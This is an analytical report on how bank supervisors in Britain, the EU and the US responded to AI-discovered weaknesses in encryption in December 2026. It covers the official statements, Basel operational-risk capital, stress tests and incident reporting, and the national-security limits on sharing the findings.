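As a precaution, the cryptographers also recommend that organisations choose the highest security level each application can support, use hybrids of methods that rest on different mathematics, and build in crypto-agility. For banks, the highest level worsens the problem of long signatures. An ML-DSA signature grows from 2,420 bytes in the smallest version to 4,627 in the largest, making it even harder to fit into a payment message or onto a card. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different ideas,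 even if they are less efficient. SLH-DSA and HQC, which do not use lattices, already provide some of that variety.

Filippo Valsorda maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he argued that the papers should increase confidence in the standards, because they show that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that these results are the best they have found. His argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the companies also published their failed attempts. CIRG has asked them to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

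### The official statements, 1 to 5 December

Rumours about broken encryption spread for days before Anthropic published. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes about ten days of these rumours and notes that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a standard built on it.

Around 1 December, the NCSC responded to the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to keep to the existing timetable, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). The agency said a practical version of the attack was "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". At this point, public accounts treated the research as an interesting result but a false alarm.

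On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the most sensitive US government networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA did not name the companies or the methods. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* that the agency did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public.

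The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances in Cryptographic* said the three bodies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly, and they listed financial services among the sectors whose companies are responsible for keeping their services secure.

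Eight technology companies supported the government's call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs.

In a second NCSC statement that day, its chief executive, Richard Horne, responded to the US advisory. The NCSC now called for urgent action, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* reports that the agency kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work.

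On 3 December, the British prime minister's office backed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), published the same day.

Whitehouse gave journalists the clearest confirmation that the secret findings were separate from the lattice papers. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he said the discovery was "new" and "valid", concerned other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

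Late in the evening, London time, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer only to the published lattice papers. He also reports that NIST will soon issue a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old methods, so banks planning around its draft dates of 2030 and 2035 should expect earlier ones.

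**5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates.

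When Moloney spoke on 3 December, the public knew that AI companies had found something, that it affected encryption in use, and that the US government did not consider it an immediate and widespread threat. It did not know which companies had made the finding, and may not yet have heard Whitehouse confirm that the lattice papers were a separate matter. NIST's statement almost certainly came after the speech, so when Moloney said the way forward was unclear, supervisors had no public description of the threat to base a rule on.

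### "Immediately accelerate" and no "immediate and widespread threat"

The NSA's two messages of 2 December seemed to conflict. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The difference is partly due to audience. The joint statement was for everyone, while the call to "immediately accelerate" was for people who run classified and military networks, where some data must stay secret for decades and the likely attackers are foreign governments.

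The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still be one or the other. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so that only a few organisations could afford it now. If so, it would immediately threaten a small number of valuable targets, and could threaten many more if someone made it cheaper.

Mosca's inequality shows that even a threat years away can justify starting to migrate immediately. The bank in the earlier example needs 7 years to migrate, its loan files must stay secret for 10, and it expects attackers to be able to break its encryption in year 12. Suppose a discovery brings that date forward to year 9. The encryption still holds today, but the last files sent under it will now be exposed for 8 years instead of 5, and the margin for replacing signature keys shrinks from 5 years to 2. A file sent today, which used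 to be safe, will now be exposed in the last of the 10 years it must stay secret. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian quotes, similarly called the change a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

The messages are therefore compatible, but the reassuring one became stronger as others repeated it. Whitehouse left out the word "widespread" and said that "there is no immediate threat". The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat "to the public", which leaves governments and perhaps large institutions out of the reassurance. They are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They know the details and evidently think it unwise to wait until 2035.

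Britain kept its dates, but Whitehouse said some organisations had treated them as more optional than intended. "These aren't optional," he said. He also said the possibility that a large quantum computer might never be built was no excuse for missing them.

### The dispute over pausing the research

According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the news site The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported a few days later that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research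 and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The case for a pause is that AI can now find a weakness in a cryptographic method much faster than anyone can replace the method. If a model finds a flaw in a week and banks need seven years to remove it, someone has to keep it secret for seven years. Any employee who knows about the flaw could leak it, and hackers could steal it from any computer that stores it. The public announcement that a flaw exists also gives other researchers a reason to look for one.

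Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued the opposite in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, others can still find the same flaw and secretly use it against banks that have had no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

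The disagreement depends largely on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. A pause would be safer if that took twenty years, since banks could finish migrating first, but if it took only one year, a pause would mainly deprive them of the warning. The known facts favour Goldwasser's view. Two competing companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, though it is not public whether they found the same ones, and companies in other countries are also building strong models. This argument does not depend on trusting Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in continuing their research.

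A pause could also prevent useful work on the new standards. Banks need to know soon whether ML-KEM has a serious flaw, preferably before they install it everywhere. A small team working with the NSA could search for one, but this would rule out the kind of collaboration CIRG asked for, in which outside cryptographers could check the results. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not announce a pause.

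### What banks can and cannot infer

The available evidence suggests that RSA-2048 is not the most threatened method. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes that finding to the Financial Times. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the same newspaper for the broader claim that the discovery does not affect RSA at all. The NSA's advisory is consistent with these reports. It recommends 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for the keys at the top of a certificate system and accepts RSA-2048 in some older systems.

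Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported contrary advice from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which the government had briefed. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA was affected. He later backed away from this and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

Suspicion has fallen mostly on 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and X25519, which protect a large share of web connections. The NSA told operators to look for unapproved methods, and its examples included every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

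Garrett (2026) cautions in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method in each family, so leaving a method off its list does not mean the method is insecure. The list that excludes P-256 also dates from 2015, long before these discoveries. But by ordinary estimates, P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations to break and RSA-2048 about 2¹¹². It would be odd for the NSA to tolerate the weaker method in older systems and flag the stronger one, unless its view of the stronger one had changed. This makes Valsorda's reading plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

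Even if the reading is right, banks still do not know how much computation an attack would take. With a million machines that each do a trillion steps a second, an attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would still call P-256 broken, because the attack would need over 200 million times fewer steps than the 2¹²⁸ that P-256 is meant to require. An attack that needed 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks on the same machines. A bank could handle the first case within its normal migration, but the second would call for emergency measures.

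Banks have better grounds for trusting the new standards than for guessing which old ones have failed. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new methods rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot verify this while the findings are secret, but the NSA's advice supports it. The agency is hurrying to put ML-KEM and ML-DSA into the networks that carry US government secrets, which it would have little reason to do if it knew of a practical attack on these algorithms.

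The NSA now also accepts a widely available hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, which Valsorda reads as a sign of urgency because the agency had previously advised against hybrids. The hybrid is meant to protect the bank if someone later breaks ML-KEM, but it would provide little of that protection if X25519 is weak.

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people using reputable services and automatically updated devices will get it without doing anything. This is good news for the connection between a customer's phone and the bank, but it is presumably much weaker evidence of progress on certificates, payment networks, cash machines and the links between a bank's own computers, where the bank has to organise the change itself.

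A bank can therefore reasonably bring forward its inventory, look first for 256-bit elliptic curves, and switch customer connections to a hybrid where its software already supports one. Nothing made public justifies shutting down a working payment system overnight. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to an upgrade without years of planning and testing, which could cost more and take important systems down.

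## What supervisors can require of banks, and how far capital helps

A bank may decide to replace its encryption early, but supervisors exist partly because banks put off expensive work. Since the 2008 crisis, supervisors have mainly demanded more capital. Moloney told the London conference that more capital was not necessarily the right tool against cyberattacks, and the rules for calculating capital mostly support his view.

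### How the Basel rules set capital for operational risk

The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition covers cyberattacks, fraud and legal costs, but not damage to a bank's reputation. Under the committee's current standard,

operational risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier.

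The business indicator measures how much business a bank does. It combines interest, fees and trading results, averaged over three years. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion, the component in billions of euros is

0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.72.

With a multiplier of 1, the bank needs €720 million of capital for operational risk, on top of what it needs for bad loans and market losses. All its capital is available to absorb any of these losses, so the €720 million is not kept separate.

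The multiplier can reflect the bank's own past losses. It equals ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8), where B is the component, L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, and ln is the natural logarithm. If this bank has lost an average of €48 million a year, L is €720 million, the same as B, and the multiplier is 1. Suppose a cyberattack then costs it an extra €300 million. The ten-year average rises by €30 million, L rises to €1.17 billion, and the multiplier becomes about 1.16. The bank now needs about €836 million in capital.

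That increase comes after the attack. In much of the world there is no increase, because the Basel Committee lets countries fix the multiplier at 1. The EU has done so, and Britain will under rules that take effect in January 2027.

The calculation does not include how a bank encrypts its payments or how fast it installs patches. Two banks with the same income and a multiplier of 1 need the same capital, even if one has finished moving to post-quantum methods and the other has not begun its inventory. Using loss history would not help much with encryption, because no bank is known to have lost money to a quantum computer.

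### What €720 million covers in an outage or a forgery

Suppose attackers stop this bank's payments for three days. The bank normally sends €6 billion a day for its customers. Repairs, compensation, fines and lost fees cost it €250 million, and worried customers withdraw €10 billion after payments resume. In a second attack, someone forges the bank's digital signature and sends false payment instructions. The bank recovers most of the money but loses €600 million. These amounts are invented to illustrate which kinds of harm capital can deal with.

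| Harm | Size in the example | What capital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, compensation, fines and lost fees | €250 million | Absorb the loss |
| Customers' payments that do not go out | €18 billion over three days | Nothing |
| Withdrawals after the outage | €10 billion | Reassure some depositors, but not supply the cash |
| Money lost to forged instructions | €600 million | Absorb the loss |
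| Doubt about which instructions are genuine | Every bank that relies on the same method | Nothing |
| Client files that attackers have decrypted | No clear price | Pay compensation, but not make the files secret again |

Capital is a source of funding rather than a store of cash, and the bank has usually lent the money out. To meet the withdrawals quickly, the bank needs cash or assets it can sell at once, which separate liquidity rules require it to hold. During the outage, even these are of little use because the bank cannot send payments.

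An outage can also stop firms from handing over collateral or meeting margin calls (demands for extra security on trades that have lost value), as Oakes, the Bank of England committee member, pointed out.

If a signature method failed, many banks would also be affected on the same day. The formula sets each bank's capital separately and does not account for a weakness they all share. If twenty banks each lost €600 million, each might remain solvent, but none could safely accept the others' instructions until they had agreed on another way to check them.

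Capital can cover the costs of a computer failure without restoring service, as happened at the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which then failed. The failure cost TSB about £330 million that year. The bank stayed solvent, but its service did not return to normal until December. No attacker was involved, so TSB did not also have to worry that an intruder was still in its systems.

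### The case for using capital

Capital still matters, because a bank left insolvent by a cyberattack is in much worse trouble than one that has only lost money. Depositors also have less reason to run if they know the bank can bear a €600 million loss. These are reasons for banks to have enough capital overall, but they don't establish that cyber risk calls for much more of it. A run after an attack may have little to do with solvency, because depositors leave when they can't see their balances.

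Another argument is that capital can act as a penalty. Most supervisors can require a bank with weak controls to hold extra capital, known as an add-on, beyond what the standard formula requires. This costs the bank's owners money, and the supervisor can remove the add-on once the bank has fixed the problem.

Supervisors have used add-ons this way after cyber incidents. Attackers stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers of the Australian health insurer Medibank in 2022. The next year the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority raised Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million until the insurer completed a repair programme. The Monetary Authority of Singapore raised OCBC's operational-risk requirement by 30% in 2022 because the bank had responded poorly to a wave of text-message scams that impersonated it. No supervisor appears to have publicly imposed an add-on for slow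 progress on post-quantum encryption.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, scores their technology controls every year, and the scores help determine each bank's individual capital requirement. Some euro-area banks may therefore already need extra capital partly because of weak cyber defences, but outsiders can't tell how much of a bank's requirement is due to them.

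It is less clear whether capital add-ons work. Digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, failed for three days in November 2021, though not because of an attack. MAS responded by multiplying the bank's operational-risk requirement by 1.5, which meant about S$930 million of extra capital. DBS had several more outages in 2023. MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8 and, that November, barred the bank from making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months. One bank's experience can't settle the question, since DBS might have done worse without the add-on, but MAS evidently concluded that capital alone was not enough.

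Extra capital requirements also cost banks money. Suppose a supervisor adds €300 million to a bank's requirement, and capital costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than borrowing. The bank pays an extra €18 million a year, enough to employ 120 engineers at €150,000 each. The add-on works if the threat of paying that sum makes the board hire the engineers. But if the bank is waiting for a supplier to deliver a security module in 2030, the add-on costs it money without speeding up the delivery.

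British policy does not treat capital as the answer to this problem. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the main kind of capital in the banking system from 14% to 13% of banks' risk-weighted assets. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank warned that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, and wrote that the completed capital review would support sustainable growth. These positions are consistent if, as Moloney suggested, protection against cyberattacks has to come mostly from something other than capital.

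### Tolerances, simulated attacks, stress tests and incident reports

**Tolerances for disruption.** A British bank must identify its important services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. Since the end of March 2025 it has had to be capable of staying within these limits in severe but plausible circumstances. If the bank in the example had set a limit of two days for payments, the three-day outage would have exceeded it, and supervisors could order the bank to invest in faster recovery. The Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025) contains examples of good practice that British regulators published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, noted that the most mature firms also set limits by the value and volume of affected business,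 because a few hours' delay can do more harm on a day when large payments are due.

A tolerance addresses a weakness in cryptography only indirectly. After an ordinary attack, the bank can rebuild its systems from clean copies. If the signature method itself has failed, the clean copies contain the same method, so the rebuilt system is as vulnerable to forgery as the old one. The bank would need to have a second way to authenticate payments already in place. A supervisor could ask for this by telling the bank to assume that one of its methods has failed and to show that it could still make its most important payments in time.

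**Simulated attacks.** Under CBEST, the British programme, hired testers study the methods of real attackers and then try them on a bank's live systems, with only a few of the bank's staff aware of the test. Supervisors then check whether the bank fixes what the testers find. Under DORA, the EU law on computer risk in finance, authorities select banks that must undergo similar tests, normally every three years. Business Quarter reported in November that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to match attackers' changing abilities.

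Testers can find an expired certificate, an RSA key that is far too short or a secret key in an unprotected file, but they can't demonstrate a mathematical flaw that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret. A bank could still give testers one of its signing keys and see whether its payment limits and fraud checks would catch perfect forgeries made with it.

**Cyber stress tests.** A cyber stress test checks whether a bank could get its services running again after an attack, while an ordinary stress test checks whether it would have enough capital left after a recession. In 2024 the ECB told 109 banks to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had damaged the databases of their main systems. All 109 answered questions, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery exercise. The ECB used the findings in its yearly reviews but said they would not affect its guidance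 on how much capital each bank should have above the minimum, so even a serious failure led first to demands that the bank fix the problem.

The Bank of England's planned 2027 stress test could examine broken cryptography if its designers included that in the scenario. Although such a test cannot fix any weaknesses itself, it is probably the best available tool for examining this risk, because many banks have to respond to the same failure together, and one bank's backup plan may depend on a partner that plans to disconnect.

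**Incident reporting.** Supervisors need to hear about an attack on one bank soon enough to warn the others. In the EU, a bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. On 18 March 2026 the British authorities published a single reporting regime for serious incidents. Firms will report through one portal and supply structured information about their suppliers, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Over 40% of cyberattacks involve outside providers, according to the same article.

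These reporting rules work badly for attacks on cryptography. An attacker who copies encrypted data to read later usually causes no disruption, so the bank has nothing to report. A forged digital signature passes the check that would normally reveal a forgery. The first report might come from a customer who notices missing money, and the bank would probably suspect a stolen password or a dishonest employee before it suspected that the cryptography had been broken.

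### What DORA requires on encryption, and who controls the suppliers

DORA goes further than the other tools. Its detailed rules require every bank to have an encryption policy that provides for changing its methods in response to "developments in cryptanalysis", the study of how to break encryption. A bank that can't change a method must take other measures to protect itself and monitor the threat. The explanatory text mentions quantum computing. EU supervisors therefore already have a legal basis for asking a bank why it still relies on a method that cryptographers have weakened.

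A bank can respond only to developments it knows about, so it could hardly break DORA by failing to replace the algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI have declined to name. A supervisor could still usefully ask for the inventory and a plan to replace whichever method turned out to be affected. But without a common date, the bank and its supervisor may disagree about what counts as soon enough.

Banks depend on their suppliers for much of the work, but for a long time most supervisors could not give those suppliers orders directly. They could only act through the banks, for example by telling a bank to put stronger terms in its contract with a cloud company. The EU and Britain have both changed this for the most important suppliers.

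In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 technology companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and fine them up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate. They can also recommend changes, perhaps including a date for supporting post-quantum signatures, but a company may decline and give its reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service, but a bank that runs its payment system on one of these clouds couldn't leave quickly without causing the kind of outage supervisors want to prevent.

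The British rules took effect on 1 January 2025, according to CMS's *BoE/PRA/FCA/HMT*. Once the Treasury has designated a supplier as critical, the regulators can make rules for it and direct it to act, rather than only recommend action. Neither system automatically covers the makers of security modules, payment terminals or cash machines, whose equipment may take longest to replace. If authorities look mainly at which failures would cause the most disruption today, they might not count those companies as critical.

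### What British authorities did in November and December 2026

On 19 November the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a consultation on how banks and other firms should manage cyber risk. The proposed guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, highlighted the advice that boards should take responsibility for cyber risk themselves. According to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026), the guidance covers both preparing for attacks and recovering from them.

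The consultation came with a set of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, which are neither binding nor part of the regulators' formal expectations. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) describes them in detail. The regulators wrote that attackers with advanced AI could exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months, and urged firms to replace periodic patching with "exposure management". A bank that scans its systems in January and April can miss a flaw that becomes public in February. Under exposure management, it would look continuously for anything an attacker could use, including wrong settings and unpatched software, starting with internet-facing systems.

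The practices also encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot" patching, which corrects a program without interrupting it. This partly resolves the conflict between patching fast and keeping services running, which Bailey's August letter left open. Hot patching avoids the planned interruption, but a patch can still be faulty, and old banking systems often can't accept hot patches. The regulators also warned that an AI tool may give different results when it examines the same system twice, so firms need to check its findings.

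In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of firms said that awareness of frontier AI had already raised management's attention to flaws and patching more than to anything else. Financial News reported that in October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52% above the peak of May 2025. That is more worrying than the slight fall in successful attacks that FINMA reported in Switzerland. But the FCA figure covers a single month, and firms that watch more closely will have more to report.

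The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained the lack of new rules by saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," and added that firms had asked for clarity about what good practice looked like. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to update than rules, which matters when the threat changes every few months. But the Swiss survey the previous winter had shown that many institutions do little without a deadline.

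*Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 30 November, before the American warning of 2 December, that the Bank had pressed for faster action on encryption at an industry roundtable. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which firms and authorities work together, has also published practical advice on how to begin the move to quantum-safe encryption, according to Financial Institutions News' *New guidance on quantum-safe cryptographic practices*.

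The Financial Policy Committee has indicated that systemically important institutions should try to move faster than the national timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). The article does not give an earlier date. Moving faster makes sense because a large bank that is late holds back all its partners. The committee can give binding directions on capital and mortgage lending, but on encryption it can only make recommendations. The PRA and FCA must follow these or explain why they have not.

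Katharine Braddick, who heads the PRA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 December that regulators were concerned about recent developments in cryptographic research, and urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans in case their cryptography proved weak, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). She spoke the day before the NSA announced the secret findings. The public reason for concern at the time was Anthropic's work on lattices, which the National Cyber Security Centre considered no practical threat. It isn't public whether she knew more.

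Braddick's request for a contingency plan may prove the most useful of the British measures. Such a plan covers what a bank does the day after it learns that it can no longer trust a signature, whereas migration replaces a method over several years. The bank might, for instance, authenticate its largest payments with shared-key codes, lower the limits on other payments, and confirm unusual ones by telephone. The two sides must exchange the shared keys before the method fails, over a channel that doesn't rely on it. Payments would be slower and fewer, but the most important ones could go out.

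The Bank's new Systemic Resilience Council, made up of regulators and senior people from financial institutions and infrastructure providers, met for the first time on 2 December. Braddick had announced the meeting to Parliament the day before. Reuters, citing two unnamed people briefed on the discussion, reported that the Bank told those present to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) repeats the account but relies on the same Reuters report, so it does not confirm it independently. The Bank has published no new deadline, and Business Quarter found no change to the existing one.

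### American and euro-area supervisors

American bank supervisors do not appear to have set a date by which ordinary commercial banks must adopt post-quantum encryption. On 4 December, ahead of a Federal Reserve meeting the following week, Sexton (2026) was still asking in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data* whether the Fed would repeat the warnings from abroad. The Fed uses its regular meetings to set interest rates, so it is unlikely to issue instructions on encryption there.

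Meghji (2026) argued in September, in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, that Swift and foreign supervisors, not Washington, were setting the hardest deadline for American banks. Swift, a cooperative owned by banks, has no legal authority over them. But a bank that can't meet its technical requirements can't use its network for cross-border payments, and few international banks could accept that. Such private rules can be more effective than guidance, though they cover only a bank's connection to the network, so a bank could satisfy Swift and still leave its customer files under the old encryption.

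Meghji also argued that three of the four remedies he proposed would need no new law. Supervisors' existing powers are broad. American banks must tell their supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and a 1962 law lets supervisors examine services that other companies perform for banks. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank $80 million and ordered it to improve its controls. A supervisor could issue the same kind of order to a bank that did not know where it used RSA, but the supervisor would have to argue that the bank was managing its risks badly even though no one had yet suffered a loss.

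The ECB acted on AI before it acted publicly on encryption. Its head of supervision, Claudia Buch, sent a letter on AI risks in July. The letter was more demanding than the British practices because each bank had to reply to its own supervisor by a fixed date, and an unconvincing reply could lead to an inspection or an order. On post-quantum encryption, the ECB can enforce DORA's general duty, but it does not appear to have published its own deadline.

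### Which gaps are gaps in power

Supervisors could do much more with their existing powers over banks. They can demand an inventory and a plan, test a bank's defences, order repairs, and impose fines or require more capital if the bank delays. The Mondaq article noted that British regulators had not yet fully used their powers over weak cyber defences and predicted that this restraint would not last. If Moloney meant that regulators lack legal powers over individual banks, the evidence is against him, at least in Britain, the EU and the United States.

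Supervisors' powers are more limited outside the bank. No bank supervisor can set a release date for an AI company's model, and few can order an equipment maker to support a new signature method. One country's supervisor also cannot switch off an old method on a network with members in fifty countries. The FSB could help with this last problem by getting its members to agree on a date for switching it off, which would require consensus but no new kind of tool.

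Bank supervisors employ many people who can assess loans, but probably very few who can judge whether a bank has combined X25519 and ML-KEM correctly. There is no published count of such staff, so the size of the shortage is a guess. Supervisors can borrow expertise from national cybersecurity centres, which is presumably why Moloney gave those centres an important role. But a centre that advises a whole economy can't examine the systems of several hundred banks.

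Missing information was the most obvious problem in the first week of December. A rule requiring banks to replace their weakest method first is of little use if neither banks nor supervisors are allowed to know which method that is. The British and American cybersecurity agencies knew more than they had published, and it is unclear how much they had told bank supervisors. Supervisors can fill some of the other gaps themselves by collecting banks' inventories, which would show, for example, how many banks rely on the same security module before its maker runs out of replacements.

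Time is the hardest resource to supply. Many supervisors probably have the legal power to order every bank to finish by the end of 2028. But a bank whose cash-machine supplier won't deliver compatible machines until 2030 would have to break the order or switch its machines off.

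## Why national security makes a common response difficult

Governments were treating cyber and quantum risks as matters of national security in the same week that Martin Moloney said they do so. AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, and what each government knew about those weaknesses seemed to depend largely on how close its ties to the United States were.

### Who learned what in December 2026

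The companies went to the US government first. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They reported their progress to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so American officials had a say in when everyone else found out.

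Martin reported that Britain's NCSC heard of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was for the NSA to answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Intelligence partners normally let whoever supplied a secret decide who else may hear it, so Britain probably could not have briefed the FSB without American consent. It isn't public whether anyone had briefed the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey.

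The European Commission said on 3 December that it shared the NSA's concerns, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*. It kept its 2030 target for critical infrastructure and urged quick adoption of the Quantum Act, a proposed EU law. It is also not public whether the Commission had received a private briefing. The Commission's computer systems had failed that morning, and its spokesman denied that a cyberattack was the cause and blamed overnight network maintenance.

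According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), banks had to rely on the NSA's published guidance, which was mainly for government networks and their contractors. A bank in Madrid or Seoul had to work out its own exposure from that guidance.

### What the FSB could have learned without the secret

The FSB's members come from 24 countries and territories, including the United States, China and Russia. Only four of the 24 (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance whose members routinely share intelligence with each other. Chinese and Russian officials would hear anything the US government told a full FSB meeting.

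Even the name of the affected method would help a rival's codebreakers by showing them where to look. VandeHei reports that US officials already feared China might steal the companies' work. He also writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The United States would therefore especially want to keep the details from a rival state with large data centres.

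Without them, the FSB could still have asked every member how much of its large-value payment traffic depends on each common method, such as RSA-2048, RSA-3072, P-256 and X25519. Officials who knew the secret would look at one line of the answers, and nobody could tell from the questions which line it was. The US government could also have told central banks a few hours ahead that an announcement was coming, without disclosing the mathematics, so that they could prepare to reassure depositors. Advance notice might leak to traders, but central banks handle similar secrets whenever they change interest rates.

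### Fixing a weakness or using it

The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive networks and also spies on foreign ones. Britain similarly combines these roles in GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, which includes the NCSC. If such an agency learns of a weakness in a widely used encryption method, it can help everyone fix it, which protects its own country's banks. Alternatively, it can keep the weakness secret and read other countries' messages until they stop using the method, but this leaves its own banks exposed to anyone else who finds the weakness.

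The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades, reflects both motives. IBM developed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. The design resisted a powerful attack that IBM and the NSA knew about and that outside researchers did not publish until about 1990. But the NSA also persuaded IBM that a short, 56-bit key was enough, which made it easier for a wealthy agency to break the cipher by trying every key.

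Keeping a weakness secret can also cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the hackers published the tool in April. In May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

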